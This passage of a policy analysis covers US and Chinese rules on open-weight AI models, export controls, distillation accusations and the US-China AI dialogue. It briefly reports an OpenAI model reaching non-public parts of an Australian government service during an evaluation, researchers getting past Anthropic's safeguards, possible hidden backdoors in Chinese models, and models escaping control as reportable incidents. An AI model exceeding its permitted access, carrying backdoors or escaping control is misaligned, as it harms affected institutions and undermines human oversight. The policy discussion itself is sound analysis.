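Publishing new weights therefore counts as an export if the model is on the restricted list. The spokesperson included open-sourcing among the exports that qualify for automatic licences and said that companies could more or less go ahead once they had filed. *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from the financial news outlet Caixin (财新网), gives the same interpretation of the draft.

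The automatic licence would be a small burden for developers, but under the draft they would be legally required to tell MOFCOM before publishing a large model. Until October they could simply upload it. MOFCOM could later replace the automatic licence with a real review by revising the catalogue, as it has done several times since 2001.

Automatic licences would not let a developer publish banned technology, such as a model trained on core data. The spokesperson did not say whether the ban on malicious-code technology applies only to specialised tools or also to general models that can write such code. If it applied to general models, MOFCOM could use it to stop developers from publishing GLM-5.3 or its successors, much as Huang proposes.

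It is also unclear what would happen if a company published weights without filing, since the weights would then be public and seemingly exempt. MOFCOM's October 2025 controls on rare-earth technology, which rest on a different law, exempted knowledge that was already public but set penalties for publishing controlled knowledge without a licence (商务部, 2025). The 2026 announcement does not warn of such penalties.

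MOFCOM stressed that companies could still freely export the great majority of AI technologies. But open releases would depend on an exception that the ministry controls, so the question in the title of CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, remains fair. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) similarly argues that Beijing is not cutting off the supply of open models but is making clear that it could.

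### What has happened since the announcement

While the ministries work on the final catalogue, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. This applies when they transfer ownership of a technology, license it for use abroad or come under a foreign owner's control. Publishing weights under an open licence presumably counts as licensing, since it permits people abroad to use them.

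Companies appear to have read the rule that way. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a 22 October commentary from 玉渊谭天, an account run by the state broadcaster, reported that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then published models and licensed technology abroad. DeepSeek had updated V4.1-Flash on 17 October, the day after the announcement. If that was the release the commentary meant, registration delayed it by a day at most. The commentary was meant to reassure people that China was not closing itself off, so 玉渊谭天 had reason to choose cases that went smoothly.

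The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Neither ministry is known to have issued a final catalogue by early December, and the interim registration lasts until one takes effect. Companies have continued to release open models, including Tencent's flagship and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is well above the two-trillion-parameter limit.

The draft may already be a compromise. 玉渊谭天 reports that officials began work on it in the first half of the year and consulted leading companies. Two lawyers who took part said the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. The October text is milder than the limits on overseas access to the best models that officials reportedly considered in July, and it does not restrict API access.

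### Misuse or rivalry

MOFCOM gave misuse as a reason for the AI controls. Its spokesperson said that if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained technology for generating malicious code, they could endanger China's national security and the common security of humanity. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, made a similar point in May. The biomedical part of the draft would also ban exporting techniques for genetically modifying dangerous microbes or strengthening them by growing them through many generations.

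Most of the catalogue's AI entries look more like protection against rivals than against criminals. They cover chip design and the technology for linking more than 10,000 AI chips, neither of which criminal gangs need. The two-trillion-parameter limit covers the models that criminals would find hardest to run and excludes small ones such as Qwen3.8-27B. MOFCOM also plans to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. This fits the aim of protecting an industrial lead better than that of preventing misuse, because an old model can still help an attacker. A defender of the policy could answer that old models add little to what attackers already have.

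The draft grants an automatic licence for publishing a model, even though publication puts it within reach of criminal groups anywhere in the world. A company selling the unpublished technology behind the same model to one foreign buyer would need an ordinary licence. The registration form also fits private deals better than open releases, since it requires the recipient, the destination and the expected price.

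荣 traces the policy partly to Manus, an AI agent developed in China. The company behind it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026 the government ordered the parties to cancel the deal, and in August Manus announced that it would stay independent. The new registration rule covers sales like this one, which put Chinese technology under foreign control.

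In the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the trade scholar Cui Fan says China's export-control catalogue can keep other countries from "cherry-picking" its most advanced technology, and the industry researcher Zhao Qiuyan says the AI entries help prevent proliferation. China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) denies that the revised catalogue targets any country. But members of the World AI Cooperation Organization have been promised easier exports, so the rules would not treat all countries alike.

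The draft does little about misuse of open weights by non-state actors beyond giving the government notice of a release. The main items that companies must register do not include safety test results. However, the idea that outsiders can check open models has some support in official circles. 玉渊谭天 argues that testing a model takes far less computing power than training one, and that open weights let more research institutes and governments find and reproduce safety problems. Loke and Casper use much the same reasoning for their second premise.

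### What could lead Beijing to stop a release

Webster thinks political dissent is unlikely to lead China to restrict open models. The most capable models need expensive hardware, and a dissident who could run one would still struggle to reach many people undetected, because Chinese internet users have to verify their identities and platforms are closely monitored.

A cyber attack is a more plausible reason for China to limit open models. If a disaster were traced to a Chinese model, China could face recriminations like those over Covid. But Webster doubts that a rise in hacking skill alone would change Beijing's mind. China was already vulnerable to foreign hackers, and an attacker needs expertise and resources as well as a model. Evidence that someone could use a model to develop a dangerous pathogen might alarm Chinese leaders more, but they could respond by requiring developers to filter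 training data or strengthen refusals.

Officials may also think they can wait. Chinese experts told Webster that American developers would probably run into new dangers first because their models are stronger, which would give Beijing time to block a release or require fixes. Based on the lag the UK AI Security Institute measured for hacking, Beijing would have four to seven months' warning. The warning would be shorter if Chinese developers caught up, and might not come at all if an American company found the danger in a model it kept to itself.

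A developer may also decide on its own that a model is too dangerous to publish. The conditions DeepSeek set in December for future releases suggest that it might do so.

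## What the United States gains and fears from open models

In July 2025 the Trump administration made the success of American open models a goal of national policy. A year later, after Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users, some officials in the same administration wanted to drive Chinese open models out of American businesses. The companies that lobby the administration are also divided, mostly according to what they sell.

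### Cheap models and American influence

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) supports open models partly because they offer start-ups independence and allow control over sensitive data. For strategic reasons, the White House also wants the leading open models to be American and "founded on American values", since open models could become global standards. The plan leaves developers free to decide whether to publish their models' weights.

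The commercial and strategic aims have since diverged. An American business benefits from a cheap model whichever country it comes from, but American influence grows only if the model is American, and the strongest open models are Chinese. Many companies prefer Chinese models to the more powerful but more expensive ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). In late 2024, Chinese open models handled less than 2 percent of the traffic on OpenRouter. By mid-2026, they accounted for about 61 percent of usage among the top models there, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026). These figures overstate the shift because OpenRouter's customers are price-conscious, but it is still too large to dismiss.

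Chipmakers lose little when an American company chooses a Chinese model, because the model still needs chips to run. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia gains from every model that creates demand for its chips. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that "open-source models that are excellent should be used". Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, earn their money by selling access to closed models, and free alternatives limit what they can charge.

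David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) quotes an unnamed source close to the administration who said that leading labs or their allies had brought officials an idea for a ban every three to five months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says his company has never advocated a ban.

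### Dependence and the chip controls

An American company that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep running its copy regardless of what Moonshot or Beijing decides. But it cannot count on getting the next version, and an old copy loses value as other models improve. Security officials worry more about what the file may contain. One of Axios's sources described a push inside the government to draw attention to possible backdoors in Chinese models. Testers can miss a well-hidden backdoor, so a clean test result would not end that worry.

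Open models also complicate the controls on chips, which are Washington's main means of slowing Chinese AI. A Chinese company needs an American licence to buy the most advanced AI chips, even through a subsidiary in another country. The controls limit both how much a company can train and how many customers it can serve. A company that publishes its weights gets around the second limit, because foreign hosts can run the model for its customers.

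In a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, Amodei calls chip controls the most direct way to stop China from building more powerful models than the United States. Alvin Graylin of Stanford and Jon Rosenwasser, a former US intelligence official, see the same controls as a cautionary example. They write that the gap between US and Chinese models narrowed over three years of tightening controls, perhaps because the controls pushed Chinese companies to build cheaper models and give them away.

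A narrower gap does not prove that the controls failed, because nobody knows how far Chinese companies would have advanced with unlimited chips. Both arguments could be right if the controls keep China from taking the lead but cannot stop it from following closely. That outcome would serve American military interests reasonably well but do little to prevent misuse, since models that are a few months old are good enough for criminals.

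Chips may also be a weaker bargaining tool than American officials hope. When Washington approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200, Beijing discouraged Chinese AI labs from buying it to steer demand towards domestic chips, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser.

### The executive order of June 2026

The administration's main response to misuse is the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. It deals with hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of cyber skills to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A model that was dangerous because of its skill in biology would not qualify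 if it were poor at hacking.

Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. The order also gives the government no power over weights that a foreign company has already published. Its text does not restrict the scheme to American developers, so Moonshot could in theory volunteer its next model, but a Beijing company is unlikely to hand an unreleased model to the NSA.

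The parts of the order that bear on Kimi K3 concern defence against cyberattacks, and are useful whichever model an attacker has downloaded. They set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches, and direct officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI security tools. They also direct the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

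### Export rules for weights and models

The Commerce Department has twice tried to treat AI models as exports. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of models whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took at least $10^{26}$ operations. As WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains, the rule did not control published weights. A company would therefore have needed a licence to send unpublished weights to a foreign customer, but not to publish them.

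The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* concluded that the control on weights had effectively disappeared, while the older restrictions on selling chips to Chinese companies remained. China's October 2026 draft has the same $10^{26}$ threshold but counts new publication of weights as an export, which the American rule did not.

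The second attempt came ten days after the June executive order. A US company had warned senior officials that researchers had found a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

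Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter was legally new in two ways. The department had never controlled an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code. It also treated API access as an export, although its published opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had said that using software in the cloud is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued. On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5, and on 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models after a review with Anthropic, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

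This kind of control works because Anthropic is an American company that runs its models on computers it controls. Commerce could not have used the same control to withdraw published Chinese weights. The control may even have helped Chinese developers, because customers abroad learned that Washington could cut off their access to Claude overnight. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days and advertised it as a model that any company could run on its own hardware. Graylin and Rosenwasser call the release a response to the controls. Z.ai must have trained the model well before 12 June, so only the timing and the advertising can have been a response. The advertising did describe a real advantage, since Washington could not cut off a model running on a customer's own hardware in the same way.

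### The charges against Moonshot

Officials had considered acting against Chinese open models in 2025. According to Axios, they discussed four measures:

- adding Chinese AI companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology;
- a public warning from security agencies about Chinese labs;
- an executive order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches;
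- Commerce rules that would treat the models as a risk to domestic supply chains.

Colleagues blocked all four because they feared stifling innovation. By July 2026 some of them had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and K3 revived the idea of a ban. Much of the alarm was about competition. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) linked the alarm to the growing use of Chinese models overseas and the speed of China's progress.

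On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable 5 by distillation (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's closed model usually breaks the terms of service, and doing it on a large scale may require many fake accounts.

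A White House official also said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, which Nvidia's chief executive disputed (Stan, 2026, *White House*). A Chinese company that buys such chips without a licence breaks the export rules, but one that rents time on them in a foreign data centre may not, because of how the Commerce Department has long interpreted remote access. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power to regulate it.

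Kratsios and other officials distinguished distillation from openness. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Kratsios defended legitimate distillation as vital to open innovation but condemned "large-scale, covert industrial distillation". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for Chinese companies that crossed the line into theft.

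Both penalties have limits as a response to published weights. The Entity List restricts what people may send to a company, but it does not bar Americans from using files the company has given away. In practice, a listing would work mainly by frightening corporate lawyers and the companies that host the model. Financial sanctions could bar Americans from dealing with Moonshot at all, but users in other countries would keep their copies of K3.

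China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and added that distillation is common in both countries. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this the Chinese government's first direct response. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied OpenAI's. Anthropic had also switched Fable 5 off for two and a half weeks in June, leaving Moonshot less time to copy it.

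Outsiders would need Anthropic's account logs or Moonshot's training data to settle the question of distillation, and downloading K3 provides neither. Distillation is therefore a poor subject for an arrangement whose main attraction is that each side can check the other's models itself.

American complaints about distillation also predate K3. A Fudan University account critical of the American campaign dates an intervention by Kratsios to 23 April. By then or soon after, both houses of Congress were working on bills against distillation, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were coordinating their defences through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

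The accusation also matters to Loke and Casper's argument, which assumes that open models are only a few months behind. Amodei thinks Chinese models are so close to the American frontier partly because of distillation. If he is right, a successful crackdown on distillation would widen the gap and give both governments more time to prepare for each new level of capability.

### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

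On 24 July, while officials were still debating a ban, a large group of companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The early signatories included Nvidia, Meta and Palantir. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, although they sell mostly closed models. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories.

The signatories concede that open weights carry their own risks, but they oppose a ban. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. Several security companies signed, including CrowdStrike, which later caught hackers using DeepSeek. The signatories ask the government to provide more computing power for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared data and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions.

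It never mentions China. This omission made it easier to sign, since a company could support American open models without defending Moonshot, but left unresolved what the government should do about the models that had caused the dispute. It also doesn't mention biological weapons, where the defensive argument is weakest.

Amodei's statement for Anthropic came three days later, on the day Moonshot published K3's weights. He opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, arguing that people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He is more worried about authoritarian governments using powerful AI for war and repression, which they could do whether or not the weights are public. He also questions whether open models favour defenders. He fears that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing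 a defence would take years.

Amodei proposes tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic has a clear commercial interest in the first two, which would hurt its Chinese competitors, but mandatory testing would bind Anthropic as well. Amodei says testing would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree to it. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because China would benefit too. Although he is a prominent critic of China, he shares part of Loke and Casper's conclusion.

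Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes a way to enforce such tests in the United States. Developers would have to pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control before selling or offering any model there. The rule would not stop a criminal from downloading a model that had failed, but it would give Moonshot and Z.ai a commercial reason to make their models safer before publishing them, if they valued American customers enough.

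Despite their quarrels, the White House, the signatories and Anthropic held similar positions on distillation. Each wanted targeted action against illegal copying, and none publicly asked for a general ban on open models.

### The order to remove DeepSeek

The government action that followed was narrower than a ban and concerned a different company. On 20 October the Department of Homeland Security published an order telling federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order was dated 24 July, the same day as the industry letter. The order rests on a 2018 law about risks in the government's supply chain and followed a recommendation from a federal procurement council, so officials had probably begun work on it before K3 appeared.

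Agencies can ask for exceptions to this order, which exempts national security systems. The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that these are hard to track. A supplier may have fine-tuned a DeepSeek model and renamed it. Read broadly, the phrase might even cover a program with some code written by DeepSeek.

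Unlike the earlier measures, this order applies to weights that a foreign company has already published, but only inside federal civilian agencies. Businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The order does not name Moonshot, Alibaba or Z.ai. It protects government systems from a supplier that Washington distrusts, but it does not keep criminals from using DeepSeek's models.

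One person Axios interviewed in July had predicted this kind of pressure, through procurement rules, threats of listing and public campaigns, and called it "slower and more durable" than a ban. Such pressure also does not require Congress to take a position on open models.

### American and Chinese interests compared

| Issue | United States | China | Effect on a joint rule about misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
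| Attacks by non-state actors | Wants to protect banks, hospitals and utilities | Says malicious code threatens its own security and everyone's | Interests overlap; the basis for a rule |
| Success of open models | Wants cheap models and American influence | Wants foreign users and developers for Chinese models | Partial overlap; each side may favour tests that its rival fails |
| Chips | Wants to limit Chinese training | Wants more chips and less dependence on American ones | Conflict, but a rule need not cover chips |
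| Distillation | Calls covert copying theft and threatens sanctions | Denies the charge | Conflict; sanctions could block a rule |
| Who bears the limits | Its strongest models are closed | Its strongest models are mostly open | Conflict; could block a rule for open models alone |
| Checks before release | Voluntary, with no licensing power under the June order | Draft requires notice of some releases, with automatic licences | No agreed power to stop a release; blocks a binding rule for now |

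The conflict over chips looks the largest, but the two governments could agree on a limit for dangerous capabilities without settling it, as long as neither made chips a condition. The dispute over distillation is harder to set aside because a rule about open models needs the cooperation of Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, the companies most exposed to American accusations. Moonshot would have little reason to discuss its safeguards with American experts while the Treasury was threatening it with sanctions.

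A rule confined to open weights would also burden China more than the United States. Chinese commentators already suspect American motives. Experts quoted in the Global Times article *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) attributed the talk of a ban to fear of losing technological dominance. Washington could ease some of that suspicion by accepting the same tests for closed American models, as Amodei suggests, but the June order does not give it the legal authority to make those tests binding.

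## The government dialogue and the place of open models in it

The United States and China first held government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation, from the White House and the State Department, raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation, led by the Foreign Ministry's head of North American affairs, objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round. Neither government explained why, but much of the Chinese complaint was about chip controls, which the diplomats at the talks had no power to change.

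The Trump administration restarted the talks through the officials who handle trade.

### The September talks and agreement

The two presidents agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials were planning a meeting before Xi's visit to Washington. The meeting took place in New York on 20 September, during trade talks between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also took part.

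Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence on AI, which doesn't list the topics discussed. On 24 September a MOFCOM spokesperson described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on setting up a channel for AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) adds that the American side proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. According to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from the state broadcaster's account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a person connected with the Chinese negotiators said that time had been very short and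 that the two sides would take up specific issues in November.

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The White House fact sheet announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the same two commitments together as the seventh of eight items. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

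*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the two texts side by side, and they differ in small ways. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses AI throughout. The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. Neither version defines an incident, lists topics beyond risks and benefits, or names the officials who will run the dialogue.

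Chinese officials did not clear this up in the following weeks. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a government spokesperson said in late September that China was willing to keep up exchanges through the dialogue. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Foreign Ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning suggested asking the responsible Chinese department, without naming it, 北京日报 (Beijing Daily) reported.

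### The November statements

Bessent gave the fullest official description of the dialogue's work on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report. He also wanted them to discuss keeping human judgement in command of the technology. These were American expectations, and China's public summary did not list these topics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

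Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, with He Lifeng present. Xi said China and the United States should strengthen "communication and coordination" against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). A longer Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), adds that Trump named super intelligence, farm goods and energy as areas for more cooperation.

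The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed more specifically that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), another Reuters report. Xinhua's accounts contain Xi's general remark about human control but nothing about military decisions. A week later neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). It would go further than the agreement Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

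### Whether the November exchange took place

Neither government is known to have announced a session of the SI Dialogue in November. On 17 November EconoTimes reported that the two sides had not published a date. On 24 November the Chinese financial news outlet Caixin still described the dialogue as due that month, in a picture caption to Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026).

The lack of an announcement proves little by itself, since officials may have held an AI session without publicising it. But China did publicise the first meeting of a comparable body, the Board of Trade, which the two countries also set up this year. The board met by video on 13 November, and MOFCOM announced this within a week (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Officials who had held a substantial AI session would have had a similar reason to mention it.

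The governments may also count the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue and the leaders talked about AI there. But their hour-long conversation also covered Taiwan, trade and drugs, which left little time to compare ways of testing models.

Trump and Xi next expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would be their fourth meeting of 2026. In Shenzhen they also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Neither government has said whether the plan will include AI.

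### Open models in the official statements

Neither government's September text on the dialogue mentions open-weight models or misuse by non-state actors. Xinhua's accounts of the Shenzhen meeting and the AI passages that Reuters quoted from Bessent's speech do not mention them either.

Bessent publicly raised the danger of misuse by non-state actors in May and MOFCOM did so in October, but the two governments have not yet done so jointly.

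The omission of open models does not show that the two governments have ruled the subject out, since the September commitments are only three sentences long and also omit biological weapons and hacking. Supporters of Loke and Casper's proposal can fairly say that "risks" includes open models. Opponents can reply that the word would include almost anything, and that no official has publicly asked to put open models on the agenda.

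The closest any official has come to discussing open models since September was a hostile remark by Bessent in the CNBC interview. He said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In the remarks Reuters reported, he did not say whether he meant open models or who was behind the attacks. CrowdStrike's cases support part of the charge, but an honest discussion of them would have to cover American models too.

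A lead gives defenders a few months to find and fix flaws using better models before models with similar capabilities can be downloaded. It is a limited defence against criminals, who already succeed with older models.

Bessent's view of the US lead in AI matters because he runs the American side of the talks. In June he called China getting ahead the biggest risk of AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He also said that China was willing to talk only because the United States was ahead. On that view, American concessions that narrowed the lead would weaken Beijing's reason to cooperate. Loke and Casper argue instead that both countries have a reason to cooperate whoever is ahead.

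### Who leads and who has the technical knowledge

Neither government has publicly named a head of the SI Dialogue. Bessent and He led the only session that either side has confirmed, and Bessent has effectively claimed the job. In June he described himself as a key figure in American AI policy and the main official for economic relations with China, according to *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026), a hostile report from the Chinese news site 观察者网. The bodies with the most expertise in testing models do not appear in the public accounts of the talks.

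| Body | What it knows or controls | Known part in the dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| US Treasury | Financial sanctions | Bessent leads the American side |
| US Commerce Department, including CAISI | Tests of Chinese and American models; chip controls | None announced |
| US National Security Agency | Classified test of models' hacking skills | None announced |
| White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Technology advice to the president | Its director, Michael Kratsios, has said publicly what the dialogue must not become |
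| Vice-Premier He Lifeng | China's economic and trade talks | Leads the Chinese side |
| MOFCOM | Export controls; advance notice of some open releases under its October draft | Reported on the September session |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Security assessments of public AI services | None announced |
| China's Foreign Ministry | Diplomacy; led the Chinese side in Geneva | Refers questions about timing elsewhere |
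| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Tests of models | None announced |

Technical staff may have attended without anyone mentioning them. If they did not, Bessent and He could agree to exchange testing methods, but others would have to carry out the exchange. CAISI is the obvious American choice because it has published detailed reports on DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, has disagreed with Bessent over chips. After the reported pause in CAISI's publications in June, Chinese experts might also wonder how freely its staff could speak.

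The main US government test of hacking skills is classified, so an exchange of best practices would probably have to rely on CAISI's published methods and NIST's draft guidance, which Chinese laboratories can already read. A meeting would still be useful because participants could ask questions, such as why CAISI limited a model's computing budget or how Z.ai counted a successful exploit. It would need to include people who have run the tests.

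China has a similar gap. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the expertise, and the Cyberspace Administration has authority over AI services. China's arrangement is tidier in one respect, because MOFCOM takes part in the trade mechanism that hosted the September talks and would also receive notice of large open releases under its draft rules. It is therefore well placed to tell Washington before a powerful set of weights is released. However, it may not want to, and the notice does not have to contain safety results.

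Testing is voluntary in the United States and China's draft provides for automatic licences, so neither side can promise much about releases. If Bessent promised that every powerful American model would be tested before release, he would be relying on the companies to agree.

Running the dialogue through trade officials has advantages. They have access to both presidents and already meet often. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that the leaders have never met so often in one year. Every summit gives officials a deadline. Unlike the diplomats in Geneva, Bessent and He can also discuss chips and tariffs in the same round of talks.

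That also makes the arrangement risky, because a quarrel about chips or tariffs could interrupt the AI talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in overseas data centres. The presidents still met and spoke warmly, which suggests that the relationship can withstand some conflict. But the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and if the two sides do not extend it, He and Bessent may have no time for model testing.

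### What the incident channel could carry

Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The purpose is similar, but deciding which AI failures are serious enough to report is much harder than recognising a missile launch. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche points out that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when to warn each other or how to respond. Without them, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

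The public statements also leave open who would staff the channel and what either side would do after an alert. 玉渊谭天 suggests that the two governments should agree on which incidents they must report, such as models that escape or go out of control, how quickly they must report them, what information they should share and what happens if one of them fails to report. This is not official Chinese policy, but the account has good access, and its list goes well beyond the exchange of views that the White House described.

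Such a channel suits accidents at a developer fairly well. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI could establish what had happened because it ran the model. Even in this case, it is unclear whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing, since the service belonged to Australia.

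The channel suits misuse of an open-weight model less well, because Bessent described it as a way for each government to notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. If a gang downloads DeepSeek's weights and uses them to attack an American hospital, neither DeepSeek nor Beijing will normally know. American investigators might discover the model's role when they examine the attacker's server. For open models, the useful warning would therefore often go from the country that suffered the attack to the country that produced the model.

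That warning could help even though nobody can recall the weights. Beijing could tell Chinese hosts to look for the same attackers, and DeepSeek could strengthen the safeguards in its next model. But Washington would have to reveal something about how it traced the attack, and Beijing might take the warning as an accusation, especially after Bessent's remarks on CNBC. A threshold limited to national security threats would also exclude many crimes, perhaps including the theft of records from Argentine healthcare organisations.

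The most useful warning about an open model would come before its weights are public, as the British and American test results for Kimi K3 did. But a worrying test result would belong in the dialogue's work on evaluation, because it is not an incident.

### The dispute over the agenda

In July 2026 MacCarthy and Schonander argued for a narrow dialogue in which technical experts exchange information without negotiating over either country's policy on open source. Loke and Casper want the dialogue to cover open models from the start. Both pairs, however, would start with regular meetings of experts. MacCarthy and Schonander also accept talks about misuse of AI in cyber attacks and weapons, and about the security of open models, but they want to exclude bargaining over whether developers may publish their weights.

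There are good reasons to leave open weights out of the dialogue. Limits on openness would fall mainly on China, and after the American threats against Moonshot, officials in Beijing could easily see a proposal on open weights as part of the same campaign. The dialogue has also had only one confirmed session, and Geneva showed how easily such talks can end. If a quarrel over open source ended these talks, the two sides could lose the incident channel as well.

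Loke and Casper's side can answer that it is hard to separate the security of open models from the question of release. A developer cannot repair the copies people have downloaded, so experts who discuss security honestly will end up discussing release, even if their governments have told them to avoid it.

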